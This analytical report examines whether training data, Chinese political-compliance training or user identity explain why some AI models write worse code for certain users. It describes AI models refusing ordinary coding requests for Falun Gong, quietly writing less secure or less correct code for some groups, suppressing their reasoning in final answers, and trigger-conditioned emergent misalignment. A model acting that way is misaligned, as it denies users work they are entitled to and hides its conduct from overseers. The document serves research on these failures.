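Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models could reproduce phrases from state-coordinated text. The team selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of such text, gave each model the first ten words of every phrase, and counted it as memorised if the model's continuation nearly matched the original. Five OpenAI and Anthropic models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. These American models were therefore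 very probably trained on some state-coordinated text, but the percentages don't measure how much, because the phrases were chosen to be easy to memorise.

Only the third study changed a model's training. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model trained on little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, another on state-controlled news on similar topics that the government had not scripted, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. All versions then received the same English training in following instructions. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 without the extra pretraining, and chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. If it chose the further-trained model's answers 50% of the time, that would mean no change.

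Training on only 6,400 scripted articles brought the score on Chinese prompts to almost 80%. The other two collections also raised it, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over best to languages that share written characters with it, such as Japanese, but English answers also shifted.

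The experiment shows that state propaganda can cause the change, but probably exaggerates its size. The text a model is trained on last tends to influence it most, and the experiment put the propaganda at the end of Llama 2's training. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles are scattered among trillions of other words.

The next two studies looked for the same pattern in commercial models. If Chinese state text influences a model mainly in Chinese, the same question should get a more favourable answer in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, both translated into one language to hide which prompt each came from. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions. When a language model judged the answers instead, the rate for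 questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Real users' questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party produced the same pattern.

The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. Waight and colleagues put about 134 questions per country to four models, in the country's official language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government. This is a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways. But the pattern did not appear when the questions were about the United States or China, so these languages do not simply produce more favourable answers about every government.

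Most of these models were old by the time the article appeared, so Waight and colleagues repeated three of the studies on newer models and found similar results. Every newer model gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports that the newer models also reproduced more state text than the older ones. It covers ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Part of the increase may come from changes in the test. Only the newer models had instructions to continue the text without comment, and they could write four times as much as the older ones. The scoring was also loosened to accept a match anywhere in the answer, but this applied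 to both groups.

### Why training data does not explain the refusals

American companies trained most of the models in these studies, and Chinese content rules did not govern that training. The models' more favourable answers in Chinese are therefore good evidence that training text alone can change a model's tone. Refusals look different. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

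On Chinese-language prompts, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o never refused. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models.

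Something Chinese developers do must account for much of the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models, and the obvious candidate is training the models to satisfy Chinese rules on generative AI. If censored Chinese text were the whole cause, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English, because English text on the same subjects is far less censored. Refusals were more common in Chinese, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The American models almost never refused, although they had very probably been trained on Chinese state text too.

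Pan and Xu also compared the full list with 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the Great Chinese Famine and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these far less often, and most models gave answers of similar length. This makes it unlikely that the Chinese models were simply worse at answering questions. It is weaker evidence against censored training data, because censors remove the most text on the subjects that Pan and Xu left out of the shorter list. The comparison between languages better distinguishes the two explanations.

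Even that comparison can't rule out an effect of the training data. Chinese developers may use a larger share of Chinese text than American ones, and what a model learns in one language partly carries over to another. Chinese developers can also filter their data to satisfy the government, so what it contains is partly their choice. Some wrong answers look like the result of facts missing from the training data. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. That could be a guess based on training data that contained little about him, or an evasion. Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

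The two sets of findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Waight and colleagues mostly compared the same model's answers across languages and measured how favourable they were. Pan and Xu's main comparison put the same questions to different models and measured whether they answered at all. State-controlled text can make any model trained on it somewhat more favourable to the government, while a developer's own training adds refusals. Waight and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of their prompts, in English as well as Chinese. This fits the account above, because a difference that large in both languages would be surprising if the only cause were Chinese text that both developers had crawled.

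### From political prose to code

None of this work measured code, but training data could still explain a quality gap in two ways. Under the uneven-code hypothesis, the code that appears near some names is worse or scarcer than other code. Under the loaded-text hypothesis, the political prose around a name moves the model away from the patterns it normally follows when it writes careful code, even if the corpus contains no bad code near that name.

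The uneven-code hypothesis, which the Post's experts raised, works only if the name appears close to code, perhaps in a comment, a project's description or the text of a web page. (Models can also learn chance correlations with the names of files and variables, which is a separate problem.) A simple formula shows how bad the nearby code would have to be:

rate with the name = (1 − w) × general rate + w × rate in code near the name

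Here w is the weight that the model gives to the association, from 0 (none) to 1 (it imitates only the code near the name). In CrowdStrike's test, R1's vulnerability rate was 22.8% for an industrial control system and 27.2% for one in Tibet. If w were 0.5, the code near "Tibet" would need a vulnerability rate of about 32% to produce that gap. If w were 0.1, the rate would need to be about 67%. Real models don't average this way, but the formula shows why scarce code is a weaker explanation than bad code. If a name rarely appears near code, the model has little to learn from, so w should be close to 0 and the model should write roughly the same code as it would for anyone else.

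The loaded-text hypothesis doesn't require the training data to contain code near the name. If "Falun Gong" appears mostly in hostile news articles in the training data, the name in a prompt may shift the model's output towards text like those articles and away from well-made software. Even a small shift could change whether the model uses a placeholder or a pasted string. But the direction of the effect isn't obvious, because news about surveillance of Tibetans could just as well lead a model to write more secure code.

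The two hypotheses make different predictions:

| Case | Uneven code | Loaded text |
|---|---|---|
| A remote place with little political coverage, such as Bhutan | Worse code, if the public code that mentions it is poor | Little or no gap |
| Taiwan, which has a large software industry | Little or no gap | Worse code |
| The same request in Chinese | Depends on the code near the Chinese name | Larger gap than in English, if Chinese state text is the source |
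| A model given extra hostile news but no extra code | No new gap | New gap |

The results CrowdStrike and the Post published fit neither column well. The uneven-code hypothesis fits the good results for American projects, but the Post also reported somewhat worse code for Taiwan, which a shortage of good Taiwanese software would probably not explain. The Post gave no rate for Taiwan, so this counts only slightly against the hypothesis. Neither Falun Gong nor the Islamic State has a local software industry, so regional differences in code do little to explain the results for them.

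The language of the prompts is a problem for the loaded-text hypothesis. The system prompts that CrowdStrike quotes are in English, but the effect of scripted news on Llama 2 was strongest in Chinese. The English word "Tibet" shares no characters with its Chinese equivalent, so associations from Chinese text should carry over to it only weakly. Li and colleagues did find 2.35 million pages from Chinese state outlets in the English part of FineWeb, more than five times as many as in all its other languages together. But those pages are a tiny fraction of English web text, most of which Beijing does not control.

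Researchers could test both hypotheses. To test for uneven code, they could find the files that mention each place in an open collection of programs and run the same security scanner on all of them. To test the effect of loaded text, they could repeat the Llama 2 experiment with coding tasks. They would need to compare the gap in code quality between prompts with and without "Tibet", because extended training on news might make all of the model's code worse. CrowdStrike's post contains no such test, and neither Waight and colleagues nor Pan and Xu set out to run one.

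So far, findings about political answers are a poor guide to code. The closest evidence of a link is Yang and Roberts's headline experiment, in which associations from censored text affected a different task. But those headlines contained the political words, which made the words relevant to the judgement. In a request for a payment page, the customer's location should make no difference to how the program handles a password.

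Chinese models can refuse coding requests in a different pattern from political questions. In supplementary results, Pan and Xu report that BaiChuan refused questions about ethnic issues, including Uyghurs and Tibetans, more often than questions about religious issues, including Falun Gong. The other Chinese models followed a similar order. With coding requests, R1 did nearly the reverse, often refusing those for Falun Gong but never flatly refusing those for Tibet or the Uyghurs. The tasks were very different, since the political questions were about subjects like riots and mass detentions, while the coding requests only mentioned a group. Still, anyone predicting R1's coding refusals from how Chinese models answer political questions would have been wrong, and predicting which programs will lack a login check is even harder.

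## Political compliance training and its side effects

CrowdStrike's preferred explanation for R1's weaker code is that DeepSeek accidentally damaged the model's coding by training it to follow Chinese political rules. There is good evidence that R1 had such training, although DeepSeek has not described it. The evidence that political training can make code less secure is much weaker.

### What the Chinese rules require

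China's July 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* apply to services that offer generated content to the public. Article 4.1 requires these services to "adhere to core socialist values", in CrowdStrike's quoted translation. The measures also ban content that threatens national security or unity, or that encourages people to overthrow the state. Article 17 requires services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities, according to China Briefing's *How to Interpret China’s First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures*.

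Technical standards turn these duties into a test. When DeepSeek released R1, the standard in force was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) from SAC/TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, describes the registration process. Before launch, a developer submits 2,000 test questions. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, and a refusal can count as acceptable. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The developer must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered.

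CEIAS thinks developers most likely write the harmless questions used to check for wrongful refusals themselves. A model could then stay within the limit on such refusals while rejecting many innocent requests near a sensitive subject, such as a request to build a website for a Tibetan charity. A model that agreed to build the website but did it badly could also pass, because none of these thresholds covers code security.

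### How a developer could comply

A developer can build political compliance into a model's weights by training it on sensitive questions paired with either polite refusals or answers that follow the official position. The developer can also use reinforcement learning, in which a second model (the reward model) scores the answers, or leave the weights unchanged and put a filter around the model.

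DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the general methods for all of these but gives few political details, all of them about the filter.

| Method | What DeepSeek documents | What outsiders infer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples | About 200,000 training samples unrelated to reasoning, some reused from DeepSeek-V3 | Some of them refuse political questions |
| Preferred answers | The same collection, which includes factual questions | Some of them give official positions |
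| Reward signals | 12,000 questions about harmlessness and a reward model to score the answers | The scoring penalises politically unacceptable answers |
| Outside filter | A keyword list, then a review by DeepSeek-V3 | The keywords include political names |

If a user's message matches a keyword, the filter sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with 11 safety standards and retracts the answer if V3 finds a violation. One standard requires compliance with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". Another forbids content that glorifies "counter-mainstream culture", and its example is explaining the significance of cults. Chinese officials call Falun Gong a cult, so this standard could easily cover it.

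On DeepSeek's internal safety questions, R1 refused 5.6% of the time without the outside filter and 27.3% with it. Those questions cover discrimination, crime, harm and ethics, so the figures are weak evidence about political refusals, but they show how much a filter can change what users see. CrowdStrike ran the weights without any filter, so the refusals it recorded must come from training.

### Refusals inside R1's weights

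CrowdStrike could read the reasoning that R1 wrote before each answer. When R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, it had often written a detailed plan first, including system requirements and pieces of code. Sometimes it wrote that the group was sensitive and that helping might break a policy, but that it would "focus on the technical aspects". After finishing the plan, it gave a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch".

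The evidence doesn't show that someone installed a separate device, as the name suggests. The same network writes both the plan and the refusal, one token at a time. If training taught R1 to begin its answers on certain subjects with an apology, an apology could become likely when the reasoning ends and the answer begins, whatever the plan contained.

R1 behaves differently when the question itself is political. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 typically left its reasoning blank on these prompts. Its answer was a stock statement favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and an explicit refusal in 2.7%. To measure how often R1 censors sensitive topics, they wrote 30 new questions for each of 96 sensitive categories. R1 censored every question in 66 of the categories and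 more than 90% of the questions in 86 of them.

A blank reasoning section does not seem to cause the refusal. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that when a smaller model distilled from R1 refused, its reasoning had often ended immediately. But when the researchers forced the reasoning to end immediately on harmless questions, the model refused only three out of 100. In other cases, R1 reasons about the subject but leaves the result out of its answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found more of the prompt's sensitive keywords in R1's reasoning than in its final answer for nearly all of the 99 most censored topics in its sample.

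Compliance also affects the answers that DeepSeek's models do give. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The announcement openly promotes American AI over its Chinese competitors, and it gives no underlying rates, so the ratio could mean 4% against 1% or 80% against 20%.

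### Where the censorship sits and whether it comes out

Naseh and colleagues gave their 10,030 prompts to DeepSeek-V3, which is the same size as R1 and contributed to its training, and V3 censored 13.4% of them. This suggests that much of R1's censorship comes from its own later training rather than from anything it shares with V3. However, the comparison exaggerates the difference because the prompts were chosen for R1's failures. The researchers also accessed V3 through Microsoft's cloud, and a commercially hosted copy may not behave like the original.

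The distilled models are harder to explain. DeepSeek made six of them by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples, and each censored 0.3% or less of the same prompts. The largest, based on Llama 70B, censored 0.15%. Yet CrowdStrike often saw stronger effects in this model than in R1. If political censorship made the code worse, a model with almost no censorship left should have had a smaller gap. Perhaps distillation passed on some hostile association without the refusals, or the code gap has little to do with censorship. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* did find refusals in a 70B distilled model, so the measured censorship rate may also depend on how researchers prompt the model.

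Other developers have removed the censorship from R1 itself. The search company Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about them, and released the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues found no censored answers from R1-1776 on their 10,030 prompts. Others have edited or compressed R1's weights to remove the parameters most closely linked to censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says that the edited models reportedly answer political questions and keep most of their benchmark performance. It concludes that R1's censorship is not a separate layer that can simply be taken off, but that it isn't permanent either.

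Anyone with enough hardware could run CrowdStrike's prompts on both R1 and R1-1776. If the gap for Tibet remained in R1-1776, R1's tendency to censor would be an unlikely cause. If the gap disappeared, the result would support some link to political training but wouldn't show which one, because Perplexity's retraining also changed the kind of text that R1 associates with these names.

There is less evidence about Qwen's weights. CEIAS cites an investigation by the China Media Project, which got Qwen3 to output the rules it was following. These included keeping answers about China positive and avoiding criticism, while answers about the United States, Kenya or Belgium were to be neutral. A model's description of its own rules may be inaccurate, but this one fits how Chinese models answer. Hirundo modified Qwen3-Coder and eliminated its gap in code security between American and Chinese clients,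 the only reported case in which changing a Chinese model removed such a difference.

### Three routes to worse code

Political training could weaken code through partial refusal. A model that has learned to refuse requests for some group may write the program but leave out some of the work. The code should then contain placeholders and lack some functions and checks, and it should fail ordinary tests as well as security tests. Code quality should also drop most for the groups that the model refuses most often.

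Some of CrowdStrike's results fit this prediction. Requests for the Islamic State had the highest rates of refusal and flaws, and the main fault in the "Uyghurs Unchained" website was that R1 never wrote a login check. But R1 did not flatly refuse requests for Tibet or the Uyghurs, so partial refusal should have had little effect on them. And in Kroiz and Singh's tests, R1 solved programming problems normally for a Falun Gong company.

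Post-training may also weaken code through negative association. If it repeatedly pairs a name with denunciation or refusal, the model may learn to write hostile or careless text when that name appears. This resembles the loaded-text hypothesis about pretraining, except that the association forms later. If so, the code should look complete but contain careless mistakes, even for groups that the model never refuses. The gap in quality should appear only after post-training and also affect work other than programming, such as a job application for someone from Tibet.

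The answers that Naseh and colleagues collected from R1 pose a problem for this route, because most of the censored ones were upbeat. Its answer about Taiwan's independence movement, for example, condemned separatism but described people on both sides of the strait as compatriots connected by blood. Training on such text would probably teach R1 to associate Taiwan or Tibet with patriotic slogans more than with hostility towards the people who live there. A negative association is more plausible for Falun Gong, which the Chinese government treats as an enemy.

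The last route is through the model's reasoning. CrowdStrike found that models that reason before answering wrote more secure code, on average, than models of the same size that do not. A sensitive name might make R1 reason about policy instead of the code, or skip reasoning altogether. *Six misconceptions about large language models* reports that R1 can drop its step-by-step reasoning when a prompt mixes in a sensitive question. If R1 skipped its reasoning on a quarter of the requests for a Tibetan control system, a vulnerability rate of about 40% on those requests would raise the overall rate from 22.8% to 27.2%.

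If this account is right, the flawed programs should follow unusually short reasoning, or reasoning full of remarks about policy. The gap should be larger on difficult tasks and absent in models that don't reason. CrowdStrike had R1's reasoning and could have checked the first prediction, but its post discusses the reasoning only for refusals. In the passage it quotes, R1 mentions the policy briefly and returns to the task, so little of that reasoning was diverted.

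### Emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike suggested the label "emergent misalignment" for R1's behaviour. The term comes from a February 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples). The set contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to general questions unrelated to programming.

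The control experiments suggest that flawed code alone did not cause the misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not arise when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on the same kind of insecure code requested for a stated educational purpose. The models seem to have become misaligned by learning that the assistant gives bad code to someone who did not ask for it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cautions that stating an educational purpose may only reduce the effect, since a study of open-weight models found significantly more misalignment after this training than in the original models.

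Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Its broader misbehaviour, too, appeared only with the trigger. This variant is the closest to CrowdStrike's hypothesis, in which a name acts as the trigger, but Betley and colleagues deliberately paired the trigger with insecure code in the training data.

Later studies reproduced the main effect, but not in every model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), GPT-4o became worse on all six benchmarks after training on insecure code, by 23.1 percentage points on deception and 13.4 on general alignment. Only two of 12 open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect consistently. The effect was concentrated in the largest models, so it may have nothing to do with where these two came from and may not support CrowdStrike. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent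 Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four GPT and Qwen models it tested. In another study, open-weight models gave misaligned answers well under 1% of the time.

Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, attributes the effect to a feature inside the model that corresponds to a toxic character. Training on bad answers strengthens this character, which then affects the model's answers on other subjects. Training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance produced more misalignment than training on insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training. In support of that view, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more, although it warns that such models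 may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

### Does the analogy hold?

Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code can give it bad values. CrowdStrike hypothesizes that political training can lead a model to write insecure code. The finding does not establish this hypothesis, because thousands of examples of insecure code may teach a model something general about harming users, while thousands of political refusals may teach it only to refuse.

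Deception in the training examples seems to matter most in the control experiments, and a polite refusal does not deceive anyone. Stock political answers are a better match because many of them mislead the person who asked. OpenAI's results with bad advice make it more plausible that false answers about history could have wider effects.

If political training had given R1 a generally toxic character, its code should be worse for everyone, but its baseline rate of insecure code was close to that of a Western model. CrowdStrike's explanation therefore requires the effect to stay hidden until a sensitive name appears. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that this can happen without anyone intending it. The paper trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model passed the standard test almost perfectly, but on two of the eight test questions it still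 gave a substantial share of misaligned answers when the system prompt resembled its earlier coding examples. A system prompt that mentions Falun Gong might resemble R1's political training in the same way.

### Experiments that start from other training

CEIAS provides the broadest evidence that political compliance affects subjects outside China. In April 2026 it asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and about Taiwan separately. The questions ranged from food to political opposition. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 based on how much irrelevant content about China had displaced the country in the question. Of the 5,760 answers about the 36 countries, 551 (just under 10%) scored 2 or 3. On sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 switched to Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter.

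The subject of the question mattered much more than the country. Questions about human rights or protests triggered the official language even when the country was Estonia, while questions about food, geography and most technology got normal answers. Translating the questions into Mandarin raised the rate of official language on the ten most affected topics from 24% to 59%. If coding requests are handled like questions about technology, mentioning a country should usually not make the code worse.

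Taiwan was an exception, with the models giving heavily politicised answers to 81% of the questions about it. Qwen answered a question about Taiwanese food by stating that Taiwan is part of China. A name alone can therefore change how a model handles a harmless request. However, CEIAS asked each model each question only once per language, and it used OpenRouter, which passes requests to different hosts, some of which may have added their own instructions. CEIAS measured political content and did not test code.

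Naseh and colleagues came closer to a direct test by training censorship into a model. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With all 30, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects, and the model skipped its reasoning more often on ordinary questions about biology, chemistry and physics.

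This last result is the best experimental support for the reasoning route, because a few political examples changed how the model approached unrelated technical questions. But its accuracy hardly fell. On 500 mathematics problems, it scored 84.6% without the Taiwan examples and 81.2% with 30 of them, a difference that chance could explain. Its score on a test of difficult science questions rose slightly. The researchers did not score any code.

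*SoK* (2025), a review of security in AI coding tools, includes an experiment in which a Llama model and a Qwen coding model were fine-tuned on 2,000 online comments, either toxic or harmless. Two automatic checkers then looked for flaws in the programs the models wrote. The paper reports that the rate of flaws rose by 16% in relative terms after training on harmless comments and by 34% after training on toxic ones. Training on hostile text appears able to make a model's code worse even when the text contains no code.

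The details are less convincing. The reported rate adds together the results of Bandit, which looks for security flaws, and Pylint, a general Python checker. Across the six matched comparisons, the rate averaged about 2.5 percentage points higher after toxic training than after harmless training, but only about 0.3 points of that difference came from Bandit. In two of the comparisons, Bandit found fewer flaws after toxic training. Most of the extra problems may therefore be ordinary programming faults. The Qwen coding model also solved only 16% of the test problems before any fine-tuning, compared with 49% for the much smaller Llama, which suggests a fault in the set-up.

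None of these experiments measures whether political training makes code less secure when a prompt mentions a sensitive group. Naseh and colleagues trained a model to censor but did not test its code, while *SoK* tested code but used neither political training nor a trigger. An experiment that measured this would need only the Qwen model trained on the 30 Taiwan examples, a copy trained on 30 harmless examples instead, and a set of coding tasks with and without the words "based in Taiwan".

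## What a model infers from a user's stated identity

A coding request can reveal something about the user. "Based in Tibet" suggests where they live, and "I have been programming for a year" suggests they are a beginner. A model may adjust its answer to these details, and users often want it to, since a beginner may need more explanation than an expert. The adjustment creates a quality gap if the beginner's program also fails more tests or lacks a security check. Such a gap could arise without any political training, and most of the evidence comes from American models.

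### How adjusting to the user can lower quality

One possible cause is imitation. Pretraining text contains many programs by beginners and tutorials for them, and tutorials often leave out security checks to keep examples short. A model that predicts what usually follows a beginner's question may write the same kind of code, even if it would write better code for somebody else.

Imitation is easiest to see when the prompt gives the model itself an identity. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and a Claude Opus model 12 coding tasks, five times each, under each of several system prompts. When the prompt cast Claude Opus as a research librarian, 55 of its 60 answers included in-character disclaimers and 12 contained no code. Its mean correctness fell from 0.92 to 0.67. If the 12 answers without code scored zero and the rest were as good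 as before, the mean would have been about 0.74, so refusing to code probably explains most of the drop. The effects of the assigned identities differed between the two models, and the librarian result comes from an unplanned, exploratory analysis. A prompt that describes the user as a librarian doesn't give the model that role to play, so it may well affect the code less.

The way developers collect ratings could also lower quality. In one common kind of post-training, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer those people prefer. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, suggest that raters who know little about a subject probably prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. If those raters' prompts also show how little they know, the model can learn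 to give less accurate answers to people who write like them.

The idea goes back to Perez and colleagues (2022), who found that models endorsed more misconceptions when the user seemed less educated. They called this sandbagging, though the word now often means deliberately doing badly on a test. They compared "very educated" with "very uneducated" users on one set of questions. According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, the 2022 study did not test publicly available models or report results for prompts without a description of the user. Without that baseline, it is unclear which group's answers changed, as with Hirundo's comparison of two defence contractors.

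If the rating explanation holds for code, security should suffer more than correctness. A beginner can see whether a program runs but may not notice that it pastes user input into a database query. Rewards for passing automatic tests should protect correctness for every user, because the test results don't depend on who asked for the program, but these rewards do little for security.

### Eighteen imaginary programmers

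Gupta and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on code. They wrote descriptions of 18 imaginary programmers, or personas, combining three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders (woman, man and non-binary) and two levels of experience (one year for juniors, seven for seniors). They told the model it was assisting a developer with that background, then gave it a problem from LiveCodeBench, the contest benchmark that Kroiz and Singh also used. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on all 1,055 problems, once with each persona and once with a neutral prompt with no persona. The two models produced just over 36,000 usable answers.

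The researchers first tried five ways of presenting the background and chose the one that led to the most references to it, so their results may overstate what happens in ordinary use.

Both models' outputs reflected the user descriptions. About 65% of Gemini's answers contained a greeting such as "Olá" or "Namaste", although the prompts were in English. GPT-OSS almost never did this, but it mentioned the user's nationality in 70% of its reasoning traces and only 17% of its answers. A user who saw only the answer would usually not know that the reasoning had mentioned their nationality.

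The effects on the code itself differed much more between models. Gemini solved 67.6% of the problems with the neutral prompt and 0.2 to 3.6 percentage points fewer with each persona. GPT-OSS solved 36.7% with the neutral prompt and 3.4 to 5.7 points more with each persona. The table averages the published results for junior and senior personas. Its maintainability index combines a program's length and complexity into one score, which is higher for code that should be easier to change later.

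| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, neutral prompt | 67.6% | 36.7% |
| Change for juniors | −2.2 points | +4.3 points |
| Change for seniors | −1.1 points | +4.8 points |
| Maintainability, neutral prompt | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| Maintainability for juniors | 68.2 | 76.5 |
| Maintainability for seniors | 72.5 | 76.3 |

Gupta and colleagues report an average loss of 1.54 points for Gemini, although the 18 differences they list average about 1.7. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, only the loss for the Indian non-binary junior persona was statistically significant. Gemini solved 78 problems only with the neutral prompt and 40 only with this persona, a net loss of 38 problems out of 1,055, or 3.6 points. The paper's odds ratio of 0.51 is 40 divided by 78, so it does not mean that Gemini became half as likely to solve a problem.

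The paper's abstract and discussion overstate how consistent these results are. The abstract describes the effects on reasoning and code quality as holding across models, and the discussion claims that neutral prompts "consistently outperform" personas on every measure. Gemini's code was more correct and maintainable with neutral prompts, but GPT-OSS's code was less correct with them and showed no significant difference in maintainability. Gemini's code also had significantly better style scores with seven of the personas than with neutral prompts.

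The abstract also calls the effects on maintainability negligible and reports every effect size as below 0.15. The measure, Cliff's delta, is the probability that a random program from one group scores higher than a random program from the other, minus the probability that it scores lower. But in the paper's results for Gemini, only three of the 18 personas have effects smaller than 0.15 in magnitude. The largest effect in the study, which the abstract omits, is −0.52 for the junior Spanish woman persona. Ignoring ties, a program written with the neutral prompt would score higher than one written for that persona about 76% of the time.

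But a lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse help. Gupta and colleagues suggest that Gemini may write longer, more explanatory code for juniors, and that comments in the user's language may affect the score by adding lines. A beginner might prefer the more explanatory code even though it scores lower.

### What is wrong with the neutral baseline

A gain with all 18 personas can't be favouritism, because they cover both levels of experience, three nationalities and three genders. GPT-OSS seems to have done badly with the neutral prompt for some reason unrelated to the user's identity.

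Unfinished answers are probably a large part of that reason. GPT-OSS often reached its output limit while still reasoning and never produced a program. With the neutral prompt this happened on 275 problems, against an average of 203 with a persona. The published success rates correspond to whole numbers of programs out of 1,055, so the unfinished answers must have counted as failures. Among finished answers, the rates are

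neutral: 387 / 780 ≈ 49.6%

personas: about 435 / 852 ≈ 51.0%

When unfinished answers are excluded, the gain shrinks from 4.5 points to about 1.4. This comparison is imperfect because three-quarters of the unfinished answers were to hard problems, so the problems left for the neutral prompt may have been easier. But it suggests that the descriptions helped mostly by getting GPT-OSS to finish its answers. It is unclear why a short description of the user's background would do that.

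Gemini's losses depend on a single neutral run too. If that run was lucky, all 18 personas will look worse than they are, so 18 losses are much weaker evidence than 18 independent results. The Indian non-binary junior's results differed from the neutral ones on 118 of the 1,055 problems, which gives a rough standard error of 1 point for the difference (√118 / 1,055), or about 0.7 points for each run. Gemini's average loss is around twice that, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

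A better baseline would keep the sentence about assisting a developer, remove only the personal details, and be run several times. Without such a baseline, it is best to compare the personas with each other.

### Juniors, seniors and nationalities

Each junior in the study has a matching senior of the same nationality and gender. Gemini solved fewer problems for the junior in eight of the nine pairs, and GPT-OSS in seven. If experience made no difference and the pairs were independent, at least 15 of the 18 comparisons would go the same way less than 1% of the time. The average gap was about 1.1 percentage points for Gemini and 0.6 for GPT-OSS. Unfinished answers could account for much of the GPT-OSS gap, because the model left about six more problems unfinished per junior than per senior, or 0.6% of the total.

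This is the study's best evidence that a model writes less correct code for some users. Imitation and ratings could each produce the difference. So could a well-meant attempt to keep the code simple, because a simple algorithm may be too slow for a contest problem, and the tests counted programs that ran out of time as failures.

Both models also did best for Spanish personas, then Indian, then Brazilian. The two orders would match by chance one time in six, and the gap between first and last was only about one point. No persona was American or Chinese, and none came from a group that any government treats as an enemy. The results are therefore only weak evidence about Tibet, though an ordinary nationality seems to have a much smaller effect than the 4.4-point gap that CrowdStrike's and the Post's figures imply.

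The security scans showed no pattern by persona, but this is even weaker evidence on that question. The scanner Bandit flagged 40 problems in about 20,000 Gemini programs and 916 in about 16,000 from GPT-OSS, nearly all of low severity. A contest program typically reads some numbers, then calculates and prints an answer. It has no database or passwords to protect, so even a model inclined to write much less secure code for some users would have had few chances to do so.

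### Earlier tests on questions

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found larger effects in 2024, but on multiple-choice questions rather than code. They put a short biography of the user before each question and tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small Llama 3-8B, all long superseded. They used the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which cover common misconceptions, and 1,000 school science questions from SciQ.

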